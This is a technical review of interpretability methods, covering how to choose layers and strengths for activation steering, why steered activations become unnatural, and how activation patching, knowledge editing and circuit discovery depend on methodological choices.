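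Nguyen, Gutiérrez-del-Pozo and colleagues (2026), in *TOPOSTEER*, propose a score that can rank layers in the opposite order to LayerNavigator. They rescale the activations and treat the individual differences as points in space. The score is the total length of the shortest set of lines that connects all the points. Points at 1, 2 and 4 on a line would score 3, while three identical points would score 0. The score therefore favours layers where the differences vary more between examples, but more variation lowers LayerNavigator's measure of separation. Nguyen and colleagues prove that the two measures can disagree, but they don't prove that a higher score makes steering work better.

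One experiment compared LayerNavigator and TopoSteer, two very different rules for choosing which layer to steer, on five models and six personality traits, steering one layer at a time. The average probability of the intended answer was 75.3% without steering, 76.6% at a random layer, 77.7% with LayerNavigator and 78.0% with TopoSteer. The two rules gave nearly the same result, and both were only slightly better than choosing a layer at random. A version of TopoSteer that ignores the lengths of the differences reached 79.2%, but its whole advantage came from one model, Qwen2.5-3B.

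Like LayerNavigator, TopoSteer chooses the same layers for every input. It requires matched pairs of examples and a difference-of-means vector. Across experiments with one, two and three layers, TopoSteer averaged 78.9%, while Nelwan and Wicaksono's method averaged 81.3% but took about twice as long to run.

*The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) recommends testing several layers on a small validation set and choosing the one where steering backfires least often. For refusing requests, the best layer was 20 in a Qwen model, 10 in a Llama model and 8 in a Mistral model. Steering at layer 20 in the Qwen model still backfired on 71% of the inputs, so even the best available layer may be a bad place to steer.

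### When the wording changes

Automatic selection can also be sensitive to the wording of the examples. In *Adversarial Robustness of Activation Steering in Large Language Models*, Le and Le (2026) substituted similar words or introduced misspellings in every question used to build the vectors, then reran LayerNavigator. They report in the abstract that the chosen layer moved by up to 17 layers, but their detailed results include average shifts of 20 and 21. The largest shifts occurred with directions from principal component analysis or a trained probe. For differences of means, the average shift was about 5 layers and the largest was about 11.

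These figures describe changes in the layer LayerNavigator chose, which may not be the layer where steering works best. Le and Le found the best layer separately by testing every layer, and LayerNavigator's choice was usually further from that layer after the alterations. For conscientiousness in Qwen3-14B, the distance grew from 1 layer to 15 with a difference-of-means vector.

A search picked the substitutions that most reduced the probability of the intended answer, so ordinary typing errors would probably do less damage. Gadgil and colleagues tried a milder change, adding a sentence to the prompt that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. Their predictor, trained only on the original prompts, still beat the fixed layer by 12–47% with difference-of-means vectors.

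### Which tokens to change

In these two-answer tests, the model's answer comes directly from the last token of the prompt, so that is the natural place to intervene. When the model writes a longer response, the experimenter can intervene at the last prompt token, all prompt tokens, all generated tokens, or all tokens in both the prompt and the response.

Steering one prompt token can still affect the whole response. Later tokens can attend to it and, as *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) explains, any words that change become part of the context for later ones. Steering the generated tokens also changes their activations directly. One method in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) uses the activations to choose which tokens to steer, changing only those whose component along the steering vector falls below a threshold.

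The choice of which tokens to steer can determine whether steering appears to work. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) used a vector for autonomy to make a model ask less and act more. At α = 2, steering all the tokens reduced asking by 0.76 standard deviations, and steering only the prompt reduced it by 0.64. Steering only the generated tokens reduced it by 0.20, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The paper concludes that the model's computation over the prompt determines whether it asks or acts. For deference, steering only the prompt worked better than steering all the tokens.

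Generation still matters when researchers select a vector. *DecodeShare* (2026) ranked 260 vectors by their effects at different stages. The vectors that ranked highest during generation raised accuracy on a later task by about one percentage point, while those that ranked highest during prompt processing lowered it slightly.

The autonomy result may also depend on strength, because the same α can have very different effects at different positions. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) measured how large α could get before a Gemma model's text broke down. The limit was 50 when steering either the last prompt token or all generated tokens, 5 for all prompt tokens, and 3 for all tokens. If the autonomy vector behaves similarly, α = 2 is close to the limit for steering all tokens but very weak for steering only the generated ones. The autonomy experiment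 tried nothing stronger than α = 2, so steering the generated tokens might have worked at a higher strength.

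## What happens as the intervention gets stronger?

As an intervention's strength α grows, the probability of a particular word can rise and then fall, and eventually the language model gives the same output whatever the prompt. Taimeskhanov and colleagues explain both patterns with a model simple enough to solve exactly, and test its predictions on real language models.

### A language model simple enough to solve

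In the simplified model, every token in the vocabulary belongs to exactly one concept. For example, a, b and c might belong to "lowercase", and A, B and C to "uppercase". There are four further assumptions:

- All the tokens in a context belong to the same concept, although the next token may belong to another.
- The probability of a next token z depends only on whether it shares the context's concept. It is a_z if it does, and a smaller number b_z if it doesn't.
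- The network has one vector h for each context and multiplies it by a matrix W to get a score, or logit, for each token. There are no layers in between.
- Training has worked perfectly, so the predicted probabilities match the frequencies in the data.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues acknowledge that real contexts mix concepts and that abstract concepts rarely correspond to a fixed set of words. Their simplifying assumptions let them study the intervention's strength separately from everything else.

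Steering changes the logits from Wh to W(h + αv), which equals Wh + αWv. Each token's logit therefore moves in a straight line as α increases. Let M(z) be the slope of that line for token z. When v is a difference of means,

M(z) = mean of log p(z) over contexts with the concept − mean of log p(z) over contexts without it

apart from a constant that is the same for every token and so doesn't affect the probabilities. If a token is three times as likely after every context with the concept as after those without it, its slope is log 3, or about 1.1. Under the four assumptions, tokens in the target concept always have positive slopes, and all other tokens have slopes of zero or less.

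### Why most words rise and then fall

To turn logits into probabilities, the network raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the total. With steering, the probability of token z becomes

p_α(z) = p(z)e^(αM(z)) / Σ p(z′)e^(αM(z′))

where the sum covers all tokens z′. Now take the logarithm and differentiate with respect to α. The top of the fraction contributes M(z). The bottom contributes the average slope of all the tokens, weighted by their current probabilities. Multiplying by p_α(z) gives

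rate of change of p_α(z) = p_α(z) × (M(z) − mean M)

A token gains probability only while its slope is above the mean slope. The mean keeps rising as the intervention gets stronger, because steering moves probability toward the tokens with the largest slopes. A token with a middling slope therefore gains probability until the mean overtakes its slope, and then loses probability. Only the tokens with the highest slope gain probability throughout, and only those with the lowest slope lose it throughout.

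Suppose a model can output "ecstatic", "happy" or "tired", with starting logits of 0, 1 and 2. Adding a vector for joy changes these logits by 2, 1 and −1 for each unit of strength.

| α | Logits | "ecstatic" | "happy" | "tired" | Mean slope | Both joy words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 1, 2 | 0.090 | 0.245 | 0.665 | −0.24 | 0.335 |
| 1 | 2, 2, 1 | 0.422 | 0.422 | 0.155 | 1.11 | 0.845 |
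| 2 | 4, 3, 0 | 0.721 | 0.265 | 0.013 | 1.70 | 0.987 |
| 4 | 8, 5, −2 | 0.953 | 0.047 | 0.000 | 1.95 | 1.000 |

The probability of "happy" rises from 0.245 to 0.42 at α = 1, then falls to 0.27 and to 0.05 at α = 4. It peaks at α ≈ 0.9, where the mean slope reaches 1, which is the slope of "happy". An experimenter who looked only at "happy" would measure an effect of +0.18 at α = 1 and −0.20 at α = 4, and could conclude that the joy vector promotes the word or suppresses it, depending on which α they tested.

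The peak also depends on the prompt. A second prompt with starting logits of 2, 2 and 1 begins where the first prompt was at α = 1. "Happy" is already past its peak there, so any positive steering makes it less likely. The same strength can therefore make a word more likely after one prompt and less likely after another, even though the vector and its slopes are the same.

The difference between two logits has no such peak, because it changes at a constant rate. This theory therefore can't explain why steering moved the logit difference the wrong way for some questions in the previous section. It does show that an experimenter who measures probabilities can see a reversal that doesn't occur in the logits.

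### The whole concept, and the cost to other predictions

The target concept behaves more simply than its individual words. If P is the total probability of its tokens, then

rate of change of P = P(1 − P) × (mean slope inside the concept − mean slope outside it)

The last factor is always positive for the target concept, so P always increases. The factor P(1 − P) is small when P is near 0 or 1 and largest in the middle, which makes the curve S-shaped. In the example, the combined probability of the two joy words rises from 0.335 to 0.845, 0.987 and 1.000. Adding up the probabilities of all the words for a concept is therefore a safer measure than tracking just one word.

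Other concepts can fall steadily or rise before falling, depending on their slopes. Words outside the target concept always peak at a lower strength than words inside it. Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest that this creates a useful range of strengths, in which unrelated words are fading but the output hasn't collapsed onto one or two words.

Steering also makes the model worse at predicting ordinary text. The usual measure is cross-entropy, which is higher when the model gives less probability to the words that actually come next. For small α,

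rise in cross-entropy ≈ ½α² × average variance of M

where the variance is taken over the next tokens for each context. In the three-word example, α = 0.1 raises the probability of the joy words by 0.05 and the cross-entropy by 0.006. At α = 0.2, the figures are 0.11 and 0.026. Doubling the strength roughly doubles the benefit and quadruples the cost, so weak steering is cheap.

There is no term proportional to α because a perfectly trained model is already at the minimum, and any change makes it worse. Real models, however, have systematic errors, so a small push in the right direction can improve them on a particular task. The result is best read as describing average performance on text like the training data.

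### When the vector drowns out the prompt

The simplified model leaves out normalisation, the step in which a transformer rescales its final activation to a standard size before computing the logits. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that, with normalisation, the output depends only on v when α is very large.

The toy vectors from the first section show why. With v = (2, 0) and α = 100, the activation (3, 4) becomes (203, 4), and (−1, 6) becomes (199, 6). The two activations started in very different directions, but after rescaling they are almost identical. Later layers can't restore the difference because they also normalise their inputs, so their outputs stay within a fixed size while αv keeps growing. Cross-entropy then levels off because the predictions stop changing.

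An experiment in this range can show which words the output step associates with v, but not how the network uses the concept when it processes a prompt, because the prompt no longer affects the result.

### Tests on eleven language models

Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested these predictions on a one-layer GPT with 9 million parameters and on ten larger models with up to 8 billion parameters, from the GPT-2, Gemma 3, Qwen3, Llama 2 and Mistral families. They steered toward 12 concepts, including joy, evil, lying and medicine, by adding a vector at every prompt token.

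The predictions about single words and cross-entropy held up well. Of the eight most likely words at α = 200, most had already peaked in probability and a few were still rising. The words usually fitted the concept. For joy, they included "happiness", "ecstatic" and "laughter". On a million tokens of web text, cross-entropy formed a U shape around α = 0 and levelled off at large strengths.

The S-shaped curve for the whole concept was less reliable. To measure it, the researchers generated 32 responses to each of 12 prompts at every strength and asked another language model whether each response expressed the concept. They describe the prediction as "more often true than false". Curves were erratic for early layers, for Llama 2, and for difficult concepts such as lying. At some strengths, the most likely token was a dash or a full stop, which produced broken text that expressed nothing.

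One of the departures came from the judge. When the researchers steered a small Gemma model toward evil, the measured level of evil rose, dipped and rose again. The early rise occurred because the judge wrongly counted responses with words such as "cold" and "sad" as evil. Giving the judge examples of related words that shouldn't count removed most of that rise. Without this check, the researchers could have mistaken the dip for a feature of how the model represents evil.

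The theory also predicts that the words with the largest slopes will dominate at high strength. This was true at the last layer but not generally at middle layers. One would expect this difference if the layers after the site transform the vector, which the simplified model doesn't allow.

### A threshold in an image classifier

An effect can also stay invisible until the intervention reaches a certain strength. Flovik (2025), in *SALVE*, studied ResNet-18, an image classifier, after training it to sort photographs into ten classes. A sparse autoencoder trained on the network's final activations found a dominant direction for each class, such as one for churches. To weaken a direction, Flovik multiplied each weight w in the last layer by

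max(0, 1 − α|c|)

where c is the direction's value in the coordinate that the weight reads. Shrinking the weight has the same effect on the score as shrinking that coordinate of the activation. The edit therefore acts like a partial removal, but it also shrinks any other information stored in the same coordinates.

As α increased, accuracy on churches stayed steady and then dropped sharply to near zero, while accuracy on the other classes stayed high. When Flovik suppressed the direction for each of the other classes, accuracy on that class followed a similar curve, but the strength at which it dropped varied.

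A gradual change inside the network can cause the sharp drop in accuracy. Suppose an image's score for "church" is 10, all of it from coordinates with |c| = 0.5, and the next-highest class has a score that stays at 4. The edit reduces the church score to 10(1 − 0.5α). At α = 1 the score has halved to 5, but the network still answers "church". The answer changes only after α = 1.2, when the church score falls below 4. If many images have similar scores, accuracy will barely change up to about that strength and then drop sharply. An experimenter who tested only α = 1 and measured only accuracy would wrongly conclude that the church direction doesn't matter.

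Flovik defines a critical strength at which the score for the class, leaving out its constant term, falls to zero. For weak edits it is approximately

α_crit ≈ Σwx / Σ|c|wx

where x is the activation in each coordinate and both sums run over all coordinates. In the example it is 10/5 = 2, well above the 1.2 at which the answer changes. For ResNet-18, the critical strength was close to the strength at which accuracy fell to 50%. For a vision transformer the gap was larger, which Flovik attributes partly to less confident predictions, since a close rival can overtake sooner. The accuracy threshold therefore reflects the competition between classes as well as how much a class relies on its direction. Reporting the score at each strength, alongside the accuracy, would separate the two.

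### Why small changes may fade

Language models may have thresholds for a different reason. *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026) reports that natural activations lie in separate regions, or basins, and proposes that later layers pull a slightly displaced activation back. Under this hypothesis, steering works only when it pushes the activation into another basin. This would fit the earlier cases in which a change disappeared within a few layers.

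If a model's later layers can correct small changes to its activations, finding no effect at low strength is only weak evidence that the model doesn't use a direction. A stronger intervention overcomes the correction, but it can also produce activations that no ordinary input would.

### Activations that no input produces

Even a swap can combine values that no single input produces together. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example. Suppose the activations for some class fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) lie on its edge, but combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and outside the disc. Grant and colleagues prove that enough swaps of this kind will produce a point outside almost any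 region, unless the region is a box with sides parallel to the coordinate axes.

They also measured the problem in practice for three methods: moving activations along a difference of means, rebuilding them with a sparse autoencoder, and swapping learned directions. With all three, the changed activations differed more from natural ones than natural ones differed from each other.

Some of these differences are harmless. If later layers use only the sign of a coordinate, changing it from 3 to 30 does not change the output. But an unnatural activation can switch on a part of the network that is inactive on real inputs. Suppose an activation h stays between 0 and 5 on every real input, and a later unit computes max(0, h − 10) and makes the word "terrible" more likely. The unit outputs 0 on every real input. If an experimenter adds 8 when h is 4, the unit outputs 2 and the model outputs "terrible".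 The experiment correctly shows that a large enough h causes "terrible", but h never has this effect in ordinary use.

The swap in Makelov and colleagues' small network, described earlier, has the same weakness because it wrote a value into a dimension that is always 0 on real inputs. An intervention can also change behaviour that the experimenter isn't measuring. It may produce the predicted answer on the test prompt while also changing the answers to other prompts.

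Grant and colleagues stress that whether such a change matters depends on the claim being made. If the goal is only to make the model say "terrible", it may not matter which units are responsible, but an explanation of why the model called a particular restaurant terrible has to involve the units that were active when it read the review.

### How far is too far?

*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) proves that adding a random vector almost certainly produces an activation that matches no prompt exactly. Text consists of discrete tokens, so prompts produce only a scattered set of points in a continuous space, and even a tiny random step will miss all of them. The proof is therefore little help in judging the effect of strength, which depends on how far the activation moves from the natural ones and how the later layers respond.

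In some experiments, effective steering moves the activation much farther than it moves naturally. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, compared steering with the natural change in activation from one task input to another. The effective steering vectors were 77 times as long as the typical natural change in one model and 26 times as long in another. They achieved 54% and 82%, respectively, of the effect of replacing the activations at all the remaining layers with those from the target input. Steering by the natural distance did almost nothing, and replacing the activation at a single layer achieved less than 2% of that effect.

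The results cover only two combinations of model and task, but in both, steering succeeded without recreating the state the model normally uses. A successful push 77 times the natural size shows that the output can be forced in that direction. To support a claim about the model's usual computation, researchers would also need to find an effect at a strength that occurs naturally.

The path of an intervention can matter as much as its size. Language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, so a straight line from Monday to Thursday passes close to the centre, where there are no days. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) compared steering in a straight line with steering along the circle, using questions such as "What is four days after Monday?". Steering along the circle gave outputs much closer to those the model produces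 without an intervention. A straight intervention of intermediate strength can therefore give a less natural result than a stronger one that reaches another day.

Unnatural activations may also explain the loss of ability at high strength. *Why Steering Works* (2026) assumes that the rest of the network processes an activation less reliably the further it moves from the natural ones. This is plausible, but a loss of ability doesn't prove it. In the simplified model of Taimeskhanov and colleagues, the output step treats every activation the same way, and cross-entropy rises only because the probabilities have moved away from the correct ones. To show that activations have left the normal range, researchers need to compare them with natural ones.

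The problem may be avoidable when learning a direction to swap. Grant and colleagues added a training term that penalises swapped activations for differing from natural ones. In the setting that Wu, Geiger and colleagues used to study Alpaca, the term made the swapped activations more natural without lowering the accuracy of the swaps.

### Weak steering early, strong steering late

The best strength also depends on the layer. *CLaS-Bench* (2026) tests this by steering models to answer in a chosen language. It has 70 questions in each of 32 languages, so a model might get a question in Russian while the steering pushes it toward English. The score combines the share of answers in the right language, F, with their relevance to the question, R:

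score = 2FR/(F + R)

If every answer is in the right language but relevance is only 0.2, the score is 0.33, so steering can't get a high score by producing fluent but irrelevant answers.

In Llama 3.1 8B, adding a difference-of-means vector at strength α = 1 was enough to score over 80% at early layers. Later layers required a larger α, and α = 5 worked best around layer 20. Strong steering made the answers incoherent at early layers but did little harm at later ones.

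The apparent location of the concept therefore depends on the intervention's strength. A researcher who tested every layer at α = 1 would conclude that the early layers control the output language, but at α = 5 would choose a layer around 20.

*CLaS-Bench* suggests that later layers store language more separately from other information, so a strong push there does less damage. Some of its other evidence supports this, such as the finding that neurons that respond to particular languages are concentrated in layers 24–28. But the length of the activations is a simpler explanation for at least part of the pattern.

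### How activation length changes the effect

Activation vectors in the residual stream tend to get longer with depth. *Control Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measured this growth in Gemma 2 2B and gives it as the reason the same coefficient has different effects at different layers. Large coefficients did more harm at early layers in that model too.

The vectors in *CLaS-Bench* all have length 1, so α is the distance the intervention moves an activation. The same α is therefore a smaller relative change where activations are longer.

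Relative size matters because each layer rescales (normalises) the activation before using it. A vector that makes up half of the activation therefore has a large influence on what the layer computes. The same vector added later makes up a smaller share and influences the remaining layers less. However, a vector of length 5 still has length 5 at the end of the network, wherever it was added, so any advantage of adding it early must come from how the layers in between respond to it.

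Matching the relative strength doesn't make layers fully comparable, though. In a model with 2 billion parameters, *Look Before You Steer* (2026) found an activation length of about 75 at layer 22 and 188 at layer 24. It scaled the steering strength by this length, so the same coefficients pushed about 2.5 times as far at layer 24, and the text became incoherent. The push was apparently the same fraction of the activation's length at both layers, so relative strength alone can't explain why only layer 24 failed. By contrast, at a late layer of a model with 9 billion parameters, most directions needed more strength than the experiment had tried.

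Repeating the *CLaS-Bench* sweep at equal relative strengths could separate these explanations. If late layers still tolerated more steering, that would support the idea that they keep language separate. Until then, the difference between early and late layers in *CLaS-Bench* may partly reflect the units it uses for steering strength.

### Combinations that work only in a narrow range

Useful combinations of layer and strength can be rare. Manev (2026), in *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs*, tried to make Gemma 3 12B answer English questions as it would answer them in another language. For example, if a public figure has two nationalities, the model may prefer one in English and the other in German. The steering vector was the average difference between activations for the answer preferred in the target language and the answer preferred in English.

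Manev tested all 48 layers with 15 strengths from 0.5 to 30, for three languages and three ways of pairing the answers. Only narrow regions of this grid of layers and strengths worked well, and nearby settings had little effect or made the match worse. The table gives the layer and strength that did best on the validation data.

| Target language | Answers unique to one language | All pairs of different answers | All pairs, including identical answers |
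|---|---|---|---|
| Bulgarian | Layer 26, strength 5 | Layer 46, strength 5 | Layer 41, strength 2 |
| German | Layer 24, strength 2 | Layer 40, strength 25 | Layer 45, strength 30 |
| Spanish | Layer 35, strength 7.5 | Layer 47, strength 7.5 | Layer 47, strength 15 |

German fits the pattern that later layers need a stronger intervention, but Bulgarian doesn't. Changing how the answers were paired also moved the best layer by up to 21 layers, even with the same model and goal.

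Some of this variation is probably chance. Each cell is the best of 720 combinations, and the strictest pairing left only about eight usable test subjects per language. With so few, one or two unusual subjects could create an isolated peak. The chosen settings did improve the match on separate test data in eight of the nine cases, so the peaks weren't all noise. But the exact layers and strengths in the table don't reliably show where the model stores each language's preferences.

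Fixing the strength and varying only the layer avoids such a large search. In *Multilingual Idioms in Sentences and Conversations Across High-, Medium-, and Low-Resource Languages*, Almheiri, Elbouardi and colleagues (2026) steered two models toward either recalling an idiom's meaning or reasoning about it. They used 0.1 times the difference of means at every layer. The best layer varied between languages and tasks, and some layers lowered accuracy.

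This strength may have been too low to tell the layers apart. For example, if the difference of means were 20% as long as the activations, the relative strength would be 2%. Averaged over languages and tasks, the gains at the best layers were between 0.36 and 0.78 percentage points. Many of the languages have about 100 idioms, so on a test with one question per idiom, one more correct answer would raise the score by about one percentage point. The best of 15 or more layers could easily show gains this small by luck.

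### Setting a limit on the damage

Taimeskhanov and colleagues recommend finding the strength at which the output clearly breaks down, then searching below it for the strength that has the largest effect while keeping the loss of quality within a fixed limit. Explanations need this limit as much as practical applications do, because if strong steering damages a classifier badly enough, its rating of a restaurant will change even if the vector has nothing to do with service.

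In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) applied a budget of this kind to four language models and seven behaviours, including refusal and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). For each behaviour, Raj chose the layer with the largest effect and then tested strengths from −2 to 2. Raj accepted a strength only if accuracy on three general benchmarks stayed within the budget, judged by the lower end of a 95% confidence interval. Raj then fixed the layer and strength and measured the effect and the accuracy again on new questions.

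The behavioural effects carried over well to the new questions, with a rank correlation of 0.945 between the two sets. Staying within the budget was harder. With a budget of one percentage point, only 37.5% of the chosen settings both changed the behaviour and stayed within budget on the new questions. This rose to 72.7% with a budget of three points and 76.8% with five.

The low figure for the one-point limit may exaggerate the damage. Suppose steering changes 3% of the answers on the smallest of the new test sets, which has 1,172 questions, and half of the changes are improvements. The average accuracy stays the same, but the confidence interval extends about one point in each direction, so the setting would come close to failing. Testing a one-point limit therefore requires larger benchmarks than testing a three-point limit.

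Raj also found that random vectors of the same length had much smaller effects on the behaviours, so disturbance alone doesn't explain the results. Some settings within the budget still harmed abilities that the three benchmarks don't measure. The procedure can also miss better settings, because it chooses the layer before it considers any damage. A layer with a slightly smaller effect might allow stronger steering within the same budget, but finding it would require varying the layer and the strength together.

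## Does the search for responsible components depend on how activations are replaced?

Experimenters who swap activations between inputs do not have to choose a strength, but they still have to decide which input supplies the replacement, which run receives it and how many components to replace at once. These choices matter a great deal in activation patching, where researchers swap one component after another to find the ones responsible for an answer. Most of the experiments below concern facts and grammar, but the same procedure applies to a concept such as service.

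### Three runs of the model

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compare three runs, again using a pair of landmarks:

1. The clean run, on "The Eiffel Tower is in".
2. The corrupted run, on "The Colosseum is in".
3. The patched run, on the corrupted prompt but with one component's activation from the clean run.

If "Paris" is more likely in the third run than in the second, the component probably carries information that distinguishes the two landmarks. A common score uses the logit difference, LD = logit("Paris") − logit("Rome"):

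effect = (LD patched − LD corrupted) / (LD clean − LD corrupted)

If LD is 4 in the clean run, −4 in the corrupted run and −2 in the patched run, the effect is 2/8 = 0.25, so the patch closes a quarter of the gap between the corrupted and clean runs.

### Restoring an answer and breaking it

The procedure above tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the clean answer. Inserting a corrupted activation into the clean run tests whether the component is necessary to keep that answer. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two directions can give different results. Suppose component C determines the answer and depends on two earlier components, A and B.

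| How C works | Restore A in the corrupted run | Corrupt A in the clean run |
|---|---|---|
| Needs both A and B | No effect, because B is still corrupted | Breaks the answer |
| Needs either A or B | Restores the answer | No effect, because B still works |

The second case occurs in real models, where "backup" attention heads can take over when researchers disable the head that normally performs the task. Heimersheim and Nanda mention an example in which the backup made up for about 70% of the lost effect, so the disabled head looked much less important than it was.

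Restoring activations can also miss the early steps of a computation. In one toy model, an attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron combines the two words to predict "Prize". If the corrupted prompt changes both words, restoring the neuron alone brings back "Prize", because its saved activation already reflects the head's output. Restoring the head alone does not. Corrupting either the head or the neuron in the clean run stops the model from predicting "Prize".

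Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, propose searching twice, once by corrupting activations and once by restoring them. A connection that only corruption reveals belongs to an "and" relationship, one that only restoration reveals belongs to an "or", and one that both reveal makes an additive contribution. The two searches need comparable cutoffs, because if one is stricter, it will miss some additive connections and the method will misclassify them.

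### Adding noise or changing a word

Meng and colleagues popularised a version of patching called causal tracing in 2022. They corrupted the prompt by adding random noise to the embeddings of its subject, such as "Eiffel Tower", and concluded that models recall facts mainly in early-to-middle MLP layers, at the subject's last token.

Zhang and Nanda compared noise with word swaps on 145 pairs of factual prompts in GPT-2 XL. When they restored five adjacent MLP layers at a time at the subject's last token, noise produced a clear peak around layer 16, while swapping the subject produced hardly any peak. As they varied the number of layers restored at once, the peak was two to five times higher with noise than with swaps. On some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J, however, swaps gave more concentrated effects than noise.

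The two methods also identified different attention heads. In GPT-2 small, Zhang and Nanda used sentences like the earlier one about Mary and John, where John gives something and the model should predict "Mary". Previous research had identified many of the heads involved, including three "name movers" that copy the answer to the output. Zhang and Nanda corrupted the second "John" and measured the change in the probability of "Mary". They found one name mover and neither of the two heads that detect repeated names when they swapped the word. When they added noise instead, they found no name movers and one of the repeated-name heads.

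The results also depend on which words the experimenter corrupts. When Zhang and Nanda corrupted "Mary" and the first "John" instead of the second "John", almost every technique found all three name movers. Changing the second "John" to "Mary" changes which name is the answer, so patching traces how the model chooses between the two names. Replacing the first two names with unrelated ones, in the same positions, traces where the model handles the names.

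Noise may give different results because it puts the network into states that ordinary text never produces, a problem the previous section described for strong steering. On clean sentences, the name movers gave 58% of their attention to the correct name. A word swap preserved this pattern with the names reversed, but noise split the attention between the two names, at 26% and 21%. When Zhang and Nanda then restored the heads that normally direct the name movers, the effect, as defined above, reached 1.04 after a word swap but only 0.49 after noise. They call the evidence tentative but recommend word swaps whenever a suitable replacement exists.

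### Patching several layers together

Restoring a single layer often has little effect, so researchers commonly restore a window of adjacent layers together. Zhang and Nanda compared this with restoring each layer in the window separately and adding up the effects. For windows of 3, 5 and 10 layers, the peak effect of restoring the layers together was 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times the peak of the summed effects. The single-layer results had only a weak peak, at layer 15.

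The layers in a window may together perform a computation that none can perform alone. Restoring them all also stops corrupted information from passing through the layers in between. Either way, a peak at layer 15 with a window of five is evidence about layers 13 to 17 together, not layer 15 alone.

### Why probabilities and logits disagree

As with the S-shaped curves in the previous section, a probability changes least when it is near 0 or 1. Adding 2 to a word's logit, with the other logits fixed, raises its probability from 0.1% to 0.7%, or from 50% to 88%. The logit difference changes by 2 in both cases.

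Measuring effects by probability can also miss components that work against the correct answer. In the word-swap experiment on names, the corrupted run gave the correct name an average probability of only 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than 0.03. One head known to suppress the correct name lowered it by 0.022. Zhang and Nanda counted a head as detected only if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean, which here required a drop of about 0.027. They therefore missed this head when they used probability, but detected it when they used the logit difference, which has no lower limit.

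The measure also affected where facts seemed to be located. In GPT-2 XL with word swaps, the total effect at the subject's last token was 4.33 times that at its middle tokens when measured by probability, but 1.22 times when measured by logit difference. With noise, the ratios were 1.74 and 0.77, so the last token seemed more important by probability and the middle tokens seemed more important by logit difference.

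Both papers generally prefer the logit difference, partly because it is unaffected by components that raise the scores of all names equally. But it can mislead, because a patch that simply damages the model may lower the wrong answer's score and so appear to help the right one. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore suggest checking the two answers' scores separately.

### Locating a fact and editing it

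Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether the best layer for changing a fact is the one where tracing indicates the model stores it. For 652 facts that GPT-J knew, they used ROME, which inserts a false fact by changing the weights of one MLP layer, and compared its success at each layer with the tracing effect there for the same fact.

At layer 6, ROME's default for this model, the correlation was −0.13, and at most layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%. However, ROME scored above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so most of the variation was probably the difference between the last layer and the rest, which left little for tracing to predict. Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other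 goals, such as erasing a fact, but tracing never explained more than an additional 3.2% of the variation. The clearest relationship appeared when they edited the model to give the correct answer despite a noisy subject, the task most similar to tracing.

Their proposed explanation is that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Information accumulates in the residual stream, so an edit at one layer may override what other layers contribute. On this view, tracing shows where the model carries the information in a particular run, while editing shows where a change can alter the answer.

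Later work suggests that tracing is more useful for choosing one layer for a whole model than for choosing a layer for each fact. Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, found that editing at a single well-chosen layer usually works almost as well as editing each fact at the layer that turns out to be best for it. Tracing chose better layers than random selection did, but a gradient-based method improved editing accuracy over tracing by up to 19%. In one of the harder cases, accuracy was 69% at the layer chosen by tracing, 83% at the best fixed layer and 89% at each fact's own best layer.

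How closely tracing and editing agree also seems to vary between kinds of model. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, studied models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. Tracing and editing both favoured the subject's last token, but the best layers for editing only partly overlapped with those found by tracing. *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) reports that, in models that process speech, edits worked better at layers and words with larger tracing effects.

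Successfully editing a component doesn't show that a behavior is located there either. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) examined the 16 attention heads, out of 1,024 in a language model, where probes best distinguished true answers from false ones. Steering those heads along a difference of means made the model's answers more truthful, and steering random heads usually didn't. But when Wang and Veitch trained an edit for each set of heads, the random sets often did just as well, and both came close to the results of fine-tuning the model for truthfulness. They then tried 24 single heads and found five that worked equally well, none of which had high probe accuracy. The selected heads may therefore have done better at first because the difference of means gave them a better steering vector.

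### How stable is a circuit?

Researchers often combine many patching results into a circuit, a small set of connections that should account for a behaviour. Each connection, or edge, carries one component's output to another. The usual procedure scores every edge on each input, combines the scores across inputs and keeps the most important edges. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how much the resulting circuit changes with the inputs and the method.

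They first computed exact edge effects in GPT-2 small, replacing one edge at a time with its value from a corrupted prompt. The standard deviation across inputs was often about half the mean. Computing exact scores takes too much computation for routine use because the model has 32,491 edges. Faster methods estimate the effect by multiplying the change in activation by the gradient of the output. With one such method, edge attribution patching, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

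The average is still useful despite this spread. With 100 independent inputs, its standard error is a tenth of the standard deviation, or about 5% of the mean for the exact scores and 10% or more for the fast ones. The selection of edges can change more than the scores do, because if the cutoff falls between two edges with similar scores, a slightly different sample can swap one for the other.

To compare circuits, Méloux and colleagues use the Jaccard index:

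J = edges in both circuits / edges in at least one circuit

If one circuit contains edges a, b, c and d, and another contains c, d and e, they share two of the five edges, so J = 2/5 = 0.4. Identical circuits score 1, and circuits with no edges in common score 0.

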